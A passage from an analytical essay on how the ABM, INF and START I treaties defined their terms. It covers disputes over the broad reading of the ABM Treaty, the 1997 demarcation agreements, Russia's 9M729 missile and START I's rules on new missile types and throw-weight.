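| Deploying a fixed laser on land | Only after both sides agree | Only after both sides agree |

Article II described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and supporters of the broad reading took this list as the definition. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued that Statement D treated advanced systems separately from traditional ones, so the negotiators must have expected countries to develop them. If the treaty already covered every future technology, the statement would have been unnecessary.

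They also relied on the negotiating record. The administration said the Soviets had rejected American proposals to ban future space-based systems. Paul Nitze, who now advised Reagan, supported this account before a House subcommittee. The Los Angeles Times reports that Gerard Smith, his chief on the 1972 delegation, was sitting beside him and said, "That is not my recollection at all."

The traditional reading fit the text better. Article II first defines an ABM system by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and then lists what it consisted of at the time. The word "currently" implies that the list could change. Article V makes no exception for new technology. Statement D opens by stating its purpose, which is to ensure that neither side deployed ABM systems "except as provided in Article III". Article III listed the interceptors, launchers and radars that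 each side could have at its fixed sites. Without Statement D, someone might have argued about whether a laser was allowed there too. Statement D is therefore not redundant on the traditional reading, which answers the best textual argument on the other side.

The broad reading also fits badly with the treaty's purpose, because it implies that the two governments permanently banned space-based interceptors but let each other test a space-based laser for the same job.

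The Senate's record from 1972 is also hard to reconcile with the broad reading. Melvin Laird, then defense secretary, told senators in writing that the treaty allowed the development of lasers for fixed systems on land but not for space-based ones. Senator James Buckley, one of only two senators to vote against the treaty, objected partly because it would stop the United States from developing and testing a laser defense in space. The Heritage Foundation nevertheless claimed that testimony from 1972 supported the broad reading.

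If Nitze's memory was right, the Soviets may not have accepted a full ban during the talks. This would be the most serious problem for the traditional reading, since a treaty binds both sides only to what they agreed. But under the Vienna Convention, the negotiating record matters mainly when the text is unclear, so the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* had to argue that the text was "at best ambiguous". The text was clearer than that, and by 1985 Moscow itself was insisting on the traditional reading.

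### What counted as developing a component

Even people who accepted the traditional reading had to decide when research became "development". Smith had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban applied once a prototype or early working model left the laboratory for field testing. That line was practical because satellites and radars could observe a field test but not work inside a laboratory. The Heritage Foundation drew the line later, at a test against a strategic missile or part of one in flight, which would have let a country test a space weapon against other kinds of target.

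The word "component" raised a similar problem, because the treaty did not specify how capable a substitute for a component had to be to count as one. An aircraft carrying a heat sensor, for example, might help a missile defence without being able to replace its radar. *Weighing the Evidence* criticised the traditional reading for preventing the planned Airborne Optical Adjunct from reaching full ABM performance in tests. Even under that stricter reading, a government could test such a sensor if it kept the device's performance low enough to call it an "adjunct" and not a component.

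"Mobile" also needed interpretation. In the 1970s the Soviets were developing an ABM system far quicker to set up than the one around Moscow, and Laird accused them of testing a mobile radar. In the report printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the State Department answered that a complete site would still take about half a year to build and that its parts could not be readily moved or hidden. This distinction was sensible, but it set a looser test than the 1972 record, in which the American delegation said that the ban covered launchers and radars that were "not permanent fixed types" and the Soviets replied that there was a general common understanding. One of the new radars could stand on a prepared concrete foundation, which left some doubt about how permanent it was.

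### The Senate's response

The administration did not act on its new reading. Nitze and Sofaer told the House subcommittee that SDI research would stay within the "restrictive interpretation" even though they thought that interpretation was mistaken. Smith still objected that the United States had "unilaterally revised" a treaty it had ratified.

The dispute then shifted to the Senate's authority. Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and told the Senate in March 1987 that the broad reading was wrong. He found some ambiguity in the negotiations but thought the evidence as a whole, including the 1972 hearings and later practice, supported the traditional reading. Congress then restricted spending on SDI tests that would have violated that reading. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it attached a condition that the United States would interpret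 the treaty as the President and the Senate had both understood it at the time.

Moscow accepted the stricter reading, whereas it had refused the limit at issue in the SS-19 case. The Senate's main concern was whether a president could discard the explanation on which senators had based their vote.

In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it would follow the traditional reading. The treaty's text had not changed, but the United States again interpreted Article V as covering space-based and mobile systems whatever their technology.

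### Numbers at last: the 1997 agreements

By then the Americans had a different reason to want clearer wording. Iraq had fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States was developing better theater missile defences, which are designed to stop shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences, but it forbade giving them capabilities against "strategic" missiles, another term it left undefined. As the Congressional Research Service explains, SALT I had counted launchers for the SS-N-5, a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km. If that range was the threshold for "strategic", the treaty might cover a defence against the Chinese CSS-2, a theater missile with a range of 3,500 km.

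The general wording that Graybeal expected to benefit the United States had become a problem for it. Washington opened talks in 1993 and proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if tests had shown it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 km/s. Russia also wanted to limit what American defences could do beyond what tests had shown, and proposed capping the interceptors' own speed at 3 km/s. The Army's main new system, at about 2.8 km/s, would have met the cap, but the faster designs the Navy was considering would not.

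The target's speed is closely related to its range. For a missile that uses the least energy needed to cover its range, an estimate that ignores the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation is v² = 2gR × s/(1 + s), where v is the speed when the engines stop, g is gravity at the surface, R is the Earth's radius, and s is the sine of half the angle between the launch and impact points, measured from the Earth's centre.

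| Range | Estimated speed |
|---|---|
| 1,400 km (SS-N-5) | 3.5 km/s |
| 3,500 km (CSS-2) | 5.2 km/s |
| 5,500 km (the minimum for an ICBM) | 6.1 km/s |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s |

A limit of 5 km/s is therefore nearly the same as one of 3,500 km, and both leave a gap below the slowest ICBMs. The negotiators adopted both limits for targets. They kept Russia's figure of 3 km/s for interceptors, but used it to separate slower interceptors from faster ones rather than as a cap. According to NTI, Russia refused in October 1996 to sign the part on slower interceptors until the two sides had agreed on the faster ones, and the United States called off the signing ceremony. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock in March 1997. That September, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements and an agreement on confidence-building measures.

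| Interceptor's highest demonstrated speed | Limits on test targets | Who decided whether the system complied |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km/s | 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Nobody had to; it complied if tests stayed within the limits |
| Above 3 km/s | 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Each government, for its own systems |

This settled the matter for slower systems, including five of the six main American programmes, which no longer needed a judgement about "ABM mode". Each government still had to apply the 1978 definition to faster systems. The agreements banned space-based interceptors for theater defence because nobody could reliably tell them from ABM interceptors. The parties also promised to exchange information and to avoid deployments that would pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic forces, but they did not define that phrase. Some Russian observers thought faster systems would need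 joint approval, but the Clinton administration denied that Moscow had a veto.

The agreements drew the criticism that Graybeal had predicted for numerical limits. An interceptor can still work against targets faster than 5 km/s. A warhead at 7 km/s is harder to intercept because it covers a given distance in about 71 percent of the time that one at 5 km/s takes. Some arms-control analysts therefore warned that a country could test within the limits and still build a useful defence against strategic missiles. Republicans in Congress worried instead that officials would weaken American systems to avoid arguments with Russia. The first objection is more serious for the treaty, because the target limits governed tests, while Article VI had also banned the underlying capability.

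The agreements never took effect. The Clinton administration first argued that they merely clarified the ABM Treaty, but in March 1997 it agreed to seek the Senate's consent, in part to win votes for an unrelated treaty amendment. It planned to submit them after the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty reducing strategic weapons. By the time the parliament did so in April 2000, the administration was seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty to permit a limited national missile defence, and Clinton never submitted the agreements.

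The old wording was still causing problems for American planners in 2001. That July, a Pentagon review group identified tests that might violate the treaty, including one in which ship-based radars would track long-range targets and another that would use ABM and non-ABM radars together. In its statement of April 1972, the United States had classified much the same conduct as testing in an ABM mode. Officials said they would change or postpone tests rather than break the treaty, but in December President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from it.

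## Range inferred from tests: the INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 set numerical limits from the start, whereas the ABM Treaty's parties took 25 years to agree on numbers for missile-defence tests. The INF Treaty banned nuclear and conventional land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The dispute that ended the treaty was mainly about whether a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, could fly further than 500 km. Nobody contested the range limits themselves, and this was one of the disputes in which the definition was fairly exact but the facts were hard to verify.

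### What counted as range

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, in the text published by the Arms Control Association, bans "shorter-range" missiles, with a range of 500 to 1,000 km, and "intermediate-range" missiles, with a range of more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 km. Each side had 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range missiles and three years to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles, and could not produce or flight-test either class again.

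Article III listed the main missiles of 1987 by name, so nobody had to measure their range. This settled the status of the Soviet SS-23. According to NTI's *INF Treaty*, Moscow said it had never tested the missile to 500 km and had included it only because the Americans insisted.

Article VII(4) set separate rules for finding the range of any other ballistic or cruise missile. A ballistic missile's range was "the maximum range to which it has been tested". A cruise missile's range was the furthest it could travel "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured by projecting its flight path onto the Earth's surface.

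The difference comes from how the missiles fly. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc once its engines stop, so an outsider who tracks it can measure how far it went. A cruise missile flies more like an aeroplane and can turn, circle or come down with fuel left. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) explains that one flight would rarely be enough to estimate a cruise missile's maximum range. Analysts would also need to estimate its weight and fuel capacity, and the answer could vary with its altitude and route.

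Suppose a cruise missile flies 450 km and burns a quarter of its fuel. At the same rate of fuel use, it could fly about 1,800 km in total. An observer who measures only the flight knows that the missile's range is at least 450 km, but can't tell whether the missile is legal.

The negotiators left some room for argument about cruise missiles. They did not explain "standard design mode" in the article or specify whether "fuel exhaustion" meant using up a full tank or only the amount of fuel the missile's owner chose to load.

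The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. A ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) was one that was launched from the ground and served as a "weapon-delivery vehicle". Its launcher could be a fixed structure or a vehicle. If one GLCM fell in the banned range, so did every other missile of its type. If a launcher had ever contained or fired a type of GLCM, all launchers of that design counted as launchers for that type. But Article II did not define "type", which the SALT II negotiators had defined using percentages.

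| Object | What decided its status |
|---|---|
| New ballistic missile | The longest distance its owner had tested it to |
| New cruise missile | The distance it could fly before its fuel ran out |
| Launcher | What launchers of the same type had contained or fired |

### Testing a naval missile on land

The treaty did not limit missiles designed for ships, submarines or aircraft, even if they could fly 2,000 km. Their designers still wanted to test them on land, where tests are cheaper and data easier to collect. Article VII(11) allowed this. A cruise missile not meant for use on the ground did not count as a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) if it was launched at a test site from a fixed land launcher. The launcher had to be used only for tests and be distinguishable from GLCM launchers.

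The INF exemption, like the ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars, depended partly on purpose. A satellite could photograph the site and the launcher, but not the missile's future use. The INF exemption was easier to police in one respect, because an army that wants to fire a missile from a truck will normally test it from a truck, while a radar can serve a secret purpose for years without changing its appearance.

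### The American case

The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, but for several years it released almost no details. In November 2018 the director of national intelligence explained the case (Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*). He said that the Novator design bureau had probably begun developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s, and that Russia had completed a full programme of flight tests by 2015. His argument ran as follows:

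1. Russia flew the 9M729 "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher. If the missile really flew that far, its range was above the lower limit.
2. Russia then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher, but kept these flights below 500 km. They showed that the missile could operate from the ground. Their short distance did not reduce its range, because a cruise missile's range depended on its fuel and not on its longest flight from a particular launcher.
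3. Russia therefore had a missile that could fly a prohibited distance and take off from a vehicle on land.

The violation became apparent only when analysts combined the two sets of tests. Taken alone, the long flights would have been legal if Russia was developing a missile for ships or aircraft, and the short ones would have been legal if the missile could not fly 500 km.

If Coats was right about the facts, the exemption in Article VII(11) did not cover the long flights. It applied only to a missile that was not for use on the ground, and Russia had fired this one from a mobile land launcher and then deployed it with ground forces. Using a fixed launcher for the long flights met one of the exemption's conditions, but the others still applied. If Russia had always intended the 9M729 for ground use, even its first long flight violated the treaty, although nobody outside Russia could have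 known this at the time.

This also explains part of Washington's delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008. Officials told Congress of their concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Moscow in May 2013. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for arms control, testified that the United States at first had no reason to rule out a permitted naval or air-launched missile, and learned only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the two-part evidence also helps explain why the Obama administration published no "smoking gun".

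The argument depends on the word "same" in its second step. Independent experts thought the 9M729 resembled the Kalibr, a Russian naval cruise missile that has flown more than 1,500 km. If the long flights were tests of the Kalibr, they could have been legal under Article VII(11) and would not have been evidence of the 9M729's range. Coats acknowledged that Russia was testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and thought Moscow had counted on those tests as cover. American intelligence therefore had to identify the missile on each flight as well as measure the distance.

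The United States said it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis. It did not publish the data that would have let outsiders check whether the missiles tested were the same.

### The Russian case

Russia at first denied that the missile existed. According to Coats, it admitted otherwise only after the United States published the name 9M729 in late 2017. Russian officials then said that the missile was an improved version of the 9M728, a legal cruise missile for the mobile Iskander-M system, which also fires short-range ballistic missiles.

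Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, gave the fullest account in January 2019. According to TASS's *Russia’s new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, the 9M729's more powerful warhead and new control system made it longer and heavier, which cut its maximum range by 10 km, to 480 km. Matveyevsky said that the missile was fuelled at the factory and that troops could not add fuel. He also said that Russia had confirmed the range on 18 September 2017, when a missile launched at the Kapustin Yar test range in southern Russia flew just under 480 km.

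A flight of 480 km would have been strong evidence of a ballistic missile's legal range, which was the longest distance flown in its tests. For a cruise missile, it established only a minimum range. The point about factory fuelling was more relevant, since a missile that could carry only enough fuel for 480 km was legal. But if the tank had room for more fuel, Russia could have extended the range at the factory, and the two sides would have had to settle what "fuel exhaustion" meant.

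The declared range of 480 km was also only 4 percent below the 500 km limit. An outsider could hardly have detected that difference from estimates of fuel and weight. The American charge did not require such precision, because it was based on flights "well over" the limit.

Russia gave two accounts of the earlier tests, which are hard to reconcile:

- Mizin (2018), in *Saving the INF Treaty*, describes a closed meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the INF Treaty's equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission, in December 2017. The Americans reportedly gave the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch, and the Russians answered that the tests were legal under Article VII(11).
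- Matveyevsky said that Russia had launched 100 missiles of various types from Kapustin Yar between 2008 and 2014, and that every surface-to-surface missile among them had a range below the INF limits, apart from strategic missiles.

Russia had little need of the exemption if no flight exceeded 500 km, and the exemption could not cover the 9M729, which was a missile for use on land. The two accounts could both be true if the long flights were of a naval missile and Matveyevsky had left naval missiles out of his total. A 2014 Russian press report gives some support for this. It quoted a defence ministry source on a 2,600 km flight in 2013 by a "naval cruise missile" launched from a platform on land.

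That would have been a respectable defence, and the Russian government could have made it publicly by naming the missile and giving the dates. As of October 2018, the Congressional Research Service had found no public evidence that Russian officials had done so. Coats said they had refused to answer any questions about the fixed-launcher flights. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained in TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018) that Washington had supplied no objective data about the alleged tests.

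### Evidence and offers of inspection

Outsiders could not decide between these accounts from public information. The right to inspect sites had ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides finished destroying their missiles. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis noted in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* that there were no verified technical details of the 9M729 and that the United States had made no evidence public.

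Other governments saw some evidence. In July 2018 NATO called a violation "the most plausible assessment". The Netherlands stated in November that it had independent confirmation of Russian non-compliance, and in December NATO's foreign ministers strongly supported the American finding. The Dutch statement is stronger evidence than NATO's, because many allies were presumably relying on American intelligence. Mizin, writing before Coats published his account, doubted that Moscow had violated the treaty deliberately and suspected brinkmanship over American missile defences.

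The two governments last tried to settle the dispute in Geneva on 15 January 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (August 2019 edition) reports that Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly to a prohibited range. In exchange, the Americans would show that their missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Ryabkov called the Russian part of the offer "unprecedented openness", which the treaty did not require (Interfax's *Russia offered to display 9M729 missile, brief U.S. on it*). The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment.

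Eight days later, Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow for foreign military attachés and journalists. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Topychkanov and Davis say in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that it is unclear whether the launcher or the canister held a 9M729. American officials objected, correctly, that a stationary canister would reveal nothing about the missile's range.

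A demonstration flight would have had a similar weakness. Russia would have supplied the missile and its fuel, so a flight of 480 km might have shown only that the tank was partly empty. Inspectors could have learned much more by choosing a missile at random, measuring its tank and weighing its fuel. This would have tested Russia's claim about the range, but it would not have established what Russia had launched from Kapustin Yar years earlier. Mizin proposed a joint group of technical experts and an American visit to the test range, where inspectors might also have examined the fixed launcher.

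The treaty's rule on launchers made a compromise harder. If Russia fired the 9M729 from an ordinary Iskander-M launcher, as some experts suspected, all launchers of that type became illegal, including those the army used for permitted missiles. Admitting a violation could therefore have forced Russia to give up its Iskander-M launchers as well as the 9M729.

The American refusal is understandable if officials were certain of their evidence, since an inspection could not make an illegal missile legal. But the United States also gave up a chance to test the Russian figures in front of others. The evidence public in 2019 made a violation likely, mainly because the American account was specific and Russia never answered it consistently. Outsiders still had to take on trust the crucial claim that one missile had made both sets of flights.

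### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations of its own, which the Russian Foreign Ministry said rested on "a very loose interpretation" of the treaty (Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*). In these cases, the two sides mostly agreed about what the United States was doing but disagreed about what the treaty's definitions covered.

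The United States tested its missile defences by firing at target rockets, some of which used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles. One of these, the Hera, flew about 1,000 km. The Russian Foreign Ministry objected that such targets had "similar characteristics" to banned missiles. In *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Thomas Moore, a former Senate arms-control aide, pointed out that the ministry had not specified which characteristics it meant.

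Resembling a banned missile did not by itself put a rocket in breach of the INF Treaty. Article VII(12) allowed rockets built from existing types of booster stage if their only use was research and development "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves". It limited each side to 35 launchers for these rockets, which had to be fixed, above ground and at declared sites. The Americans replied that the Hera was a booster of this kind and had never carried a warhead. The Hera fits the wording because the interceptor under test is an object other than the booster. Mizin's statement that the treaty prohibited producing such missiles for any purpose overlooks Article VII(12).

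Russia had a better textual argument about armed drones. They are unmanned and self-propelled, fly by aerodynamic lift and deliver weapons, and some American models had ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. These features are close to the treaty's literal description of a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM).

Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, replied that "a UAV is a UAV", meaning an unmanned aerial vehicle, and not a cruise missile (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13*). This assumed that drones fell outside the treaty's own definition of a cruise missile. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, gave a more useful reason, that drones are "two-way, reusable systems". The Congressional Research Service added that drones have remote pilots and so might not be "unmanned", but that word ordinarily means that nobody is aboard.

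The treaty's definition of a cruise missile did not mention reuse, but other parts of the treaty fit only a one-way weapon. Article VII(4) measured a cruise missile's range to its "point of impact", after it had run out of fuel, whereas a drone is supposed to land before its fuel runs out. Article II described launchers as fixed structures or special vehicles, and a drone can take off from a runway. Read as a whole, the treaty favoured the American position. Adding "one-way" to the definition would have ended the argument, but the negotiators had less reason to think of it in 1987. Mizin suggested making attack drones a separate category with their own rules.

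Russia's most serious complaint concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States put a version on land in Romania, where the site began operating in 2016, and planned another in Poland. These sites, called Aegis Ashore, were to fire SM-3 interceptors, which the treaty exempted because they hit only objects above the Earth's surface. Russia argued that the launchers could also fire Tomahawks, and that putting them on land therefore violated the treaty.

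The treaty's definitions were partly circular. A GLCM launcher was a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs), and a GLCM was a cruise missile launched from the ground. A Tomahawk fired from a ship was therefore not a GLCM, but one fired from the American launchers in Romania would be, and its launcher would become a GLCM launcher. Until that happened, the American launchers had neither contained nor fired a banned missile. Theodore Postol, an American critic of the system, made a narrower claim than Russia's, arguing that the sites would violate the treaty if they held cruise missiles.

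American officials also said that the land version was a different launcher, which shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment that a Tomahawk needs. This may have been true, but the software could not be checked by satellite. SALT II had required visible differences between bombers and tankers of the same design, but the INF Treaty had no such rule for launchers. The Congressional Research Service thought the United States could usefully do more to convince Russia, even though the treaty did not oblige it to. Former officials from both countries suggested letting Russians inspect the sites, or altering the launchers so that a cruise missile would not fit.

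Russia defended the 9M729 by citing how far it had flown, but objected to the Mk-41 launcher because of what it could fire. The United States applied the opposite tests, judging the missile by how far it could fly and its own launchers by what they had fired. The treaty's test was capability for cruise missiles and past use for launchers, so the American position was closer to the text in both disputes, although the two governments can look equally opportunistic. Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 was stronger as a criticism of the treaty, which did little to stop a country from preparing launchers on land and adding the missiles later.

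### The RS-26

The rule for ballistic missiles caused a separate argument, mostly among Americans. Russia reportedly tested a new missile, the RS-26, four times from a mobile launcher:

| Date | Route | Approximate distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Plesetsk to Kura | 5,800 km | Failed |
| May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kura | 5,800 km | Succeeded |
| October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | 2,050 km | Succeeded |
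| June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | 2,050 km | Succeeded |

The RS-26's successful flight in May 2012 went about 300 km beyond the INF limit. Under Article VII(4), that flight made the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, subject to the New START treaty on strategic weapons, regardless of how many shorter flights followed. Some analysts still suspected that Russia had designed the missile for intermediate-range targets and had made one long flight to exempt it from the INF Treaty.

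Senators had foreseen this in 1988, when they asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile like the banned SS-20, fly it once beyond 5,500 km and then test it at shorter distances. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, confirmed that a single longer flight would put a missile outside the treaty. The State Department later qualified his answer in a letter, saying that if the long flight used a different configuration from the other tests, such as one warhead instead of several, the missile in the shorter tests might count as a new type that the treaty covered. The letter included no sign of whether Moscow agreed, so it had much the same weakness as the unilateral statements of 1972.

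The qualification could have applied to the RS-26. The first three tests reportedly carried a single warhead, and the fourth a "new combat payload" that may have had several. But the October 2012 flight was also short, apparently with a single warhead, and the letter allowed short flights in the same configuration as a long one. Russia had another reason to fire towards Sary Shagan, which has the radars it uses for missile-defence tests. It had fired older SS-25s there to study how to get past defences.

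The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation, and in 2018 it said its complaint concerned a different missile. This was correct under the treaty's text. The rule gave a clear answer from a single measurement, but it also let a country choose which treaty would cover its missile.

### The end of the treaty and the missile's use in Ukraine

On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply. Both countries suspended their obligations in early February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

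Russia promised not to deploy land-based missiles of intermediate or shorter range in any region where the United States had not done so. In September President Putin invited NATO countries to do the same. NATO rejected the offer as not credible because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. France, however, thought the proposal might be a basis for discussion. The dispute over the 9M729's range also affected the moratorium, since by Russia's figures the missile fell outside the ranges it covered.

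In 2025 Russia cancelled the moratorium. prm.ua's *Russia used a nuclear-capable 9M729 missile against Ukraine* (2025) reports that Moscow announced it would no longer limit where it deployed intermediate-range missiles, and that it began a new series of 9M729 attacks on Ukraine on 21 August.

Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported in October that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, had confirmed Russia's use of the 9M729. Another senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had fired it 23 times since August, and twice in 2022. One missile fired on 5 October flew more than 1,200 km. Analysts cited in The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) put the 9M729's range at up to 2,500 km. Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine*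 (2025) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, referred journalists to the defence ministry when asked about the Reuters report. The ministry had not immediately replied to Reuters.

The figures come from one side in a war. If the longest flight is reported correctly, the missile flew two and a half times the range Matveyevsky had given. This does not quite prove that he was wrong in 2019, because Russia was free to build a version with more fuel after the treaty ended. But that would have been a major redesign, and the simpler explanation is that the missile could already fly well over 500 km when Russia displayed its canister.

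## What later treaties defined more exactly, and what better wording could not prevent

The INF Treaty set its limits in kilometres, but after May 2001 neither side had the right to send inspectors to check them. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, combined exact terms with data exchanges and with inspections that continued until it expired. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. An annex, which the State Department published as *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines 124 terms, several of them in ways that dealt with disputes from the 1970s and 1980s.

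### Repairs in START I

START I replaced some of SALT II's comparisons with numbers. SALT II had defined a heavy ICBM as one heavier than the SS-19, but did not give the SS-19's weight. START I defined it as one with a launch-weight above 106,000 kg or a throw-weight above 4,350 kg. SALT II had counted a new aircraft as a heavy bomber if it could do a heavy bomber's job in a "similar or superior" manner. Under START I, a bomber was generally heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 km without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kg of weapons, or if it was equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 km.

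Satellite photographs cannot show an aircraft's range, so the negotiators added a test based on size. A bomber whose area, seen from above, exceeded 310 square metres counted as heavy unless its owner satisfied the other side that it met neither criterion. This put the burden of proof on the government that had the information.

START I also avoided the verb "develop". Instead, it banned the two sides from "producing" certain weapons, and defined production to include building a single one. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, available from the Federation of American Scientists, says this was because production is easier to verify than development, and because the two governments disagreed about what "develop" meant in the ABM Treaty.

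The rule on new types changed more, because it had a different purpose in START I. SALT II allowed each side only one new light ICBM, so Moscow had a reason to call the SS-25 an old missile. START I allowed any number of new types, except heavy ones. But it fixed the number of warheads counted for each existing type and barred the owner from raising that number, so a government that wanted to put more warheads on a missile had a reason to call the missile new.

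| Difference that made a missile new | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages, or solid or liquid propellant | Any change | Any change |
| Launch-weight | More than 5 percent | 10 percent or more |
| Length | More than 5 percent | 10 percent or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5 percent | 5 percent or more, for the first stage |
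| Throw-weight | More than 5 percent | An increase of 21 percent or more, if the first stage's length also changed by at least 5 percent |

Under START I, a missile was new only if it differed in at least one of these ways from every type already declared. According to the commentary, the aim was to make a government do significant engineering work and flight-testing before it could claim a new type. A separate rule barred either side from raising an existing type's throw-weight by more than 21 percent. A missile with 30 percent more throw-weight and no other change would have broken the treaty, because it exceeded the limit for an existing type without qualifying as a new one.

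The SS-25 dispute had depended on the weight of the SS-13, which SALT II did not record. For START I, the two governments exchanged technical data on their missiles and promised to report changes. Each had to exhibit a missile of every type so the other's inspectors could compare it with the declared figures. If one government declared a missile new because of its launch weight, the other could weigh the old and new missiles, or the two could agree on another way to find the weights.

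START I listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as two separate existing types, which gave both missiles an agreed status. The listing did not prove the American charge of the 1980s, because START I used different tests.

SALT II had banned encrypting telemetry only when doing so impeded verification, and the two sides never agreed on when it did. Article X of START I required each side to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test. It banned encrypting the data, jamming it, or recording it on board instead of broadcasting it, with exceptions for up to 11 tests a year. After each flight, the testing side gave the other side tapes and data to help interpret them. Because the ban was general, American negotiators also did not have to list the channels they needed.

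### How to calculate throw-weight

START I also specified how to calculate throw-weight from a flight test. The State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* defined it, for most missiles, as the weight of everything that separated from the final stage, excluding the protective nose cover and the fuel the stage had burned. The highest figure from any test generally applied to every missile of that type.

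Several detailed rules prevented a government from understating a missile's throw-weight. Suppose a missile's final stage reaches 7,000 metres per second but is set to drop 500 kg of ballast at 6,900. The missile has shown that it can carry the extra weight almost all the way, but a count of what remains when the engine stops would leave the ballast out. START I therefore counted whatever separated after the stage came within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed, which in this example is anything dropped from 6,000 upwards.

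A government could also have understated a new ICBM's throw-weight by testing it with a light load. To prevent this, the protocol required the declared figure to be at least the weight the missile could theoretically carry 11,000 km if it started with full tanks and burned almost all its fuel. The Soviets worried that heavy instruments on early flights would inflate the figure, so the protocol ignored the first seven tests unless their throw-weight exceeded that of later tests by a wide margin. The delegations also accepted a Soviet statement of February 1991 that "weight" meant static weight at sea level.

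The two sides still disagreed before they signed. The protocol had a second formula for missiles whose final stage released the warheads itself, without a separate bus. It added the weight of the stage and its remaining fuel, giving a higher throw-weight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, the Americans thought both sides had written the formula for one missile, the Soviet submarine-launched SS-N-23. Late in the talks, the Soviets declared they had no missile that released its warheads this way.

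The START negotiators had defined throw-weight in great detail, but they still disagreed about which part of the definition applied to the SS-N-23. On 29 July 1991, two days before the signing, the United States agreed to apply the ordinary formula to that missile, but reserved the right to challenge similar missiles in future.

### Topol-M, Yars and the START I record

Russia's next ICBM, the Topol-M, caused a dispute before it was first deployed. Its Russian name, RS-12M Variant 2, made it sound like a version of the RS-12M (the SS-25), while its American name, SS-X-27, made it sound like a separate missile. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, reports that in December 1993 Russia moved what it described as a training model out of the factory at Votkinsk and refused to let American inspectors use all the procedures the INF Treaty allowed. The two sides eventually replaced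 the right to image the contents of a missile canister with "selective imaging".

Under START I, whether the Topol-M was a new type depended on measurements, not on the names given to it. The Department of Defense published a list of the treaty commission's agreements, which includes one on exhibiting the missile. SALT II had not provided for such an exhibition of the SS-25.

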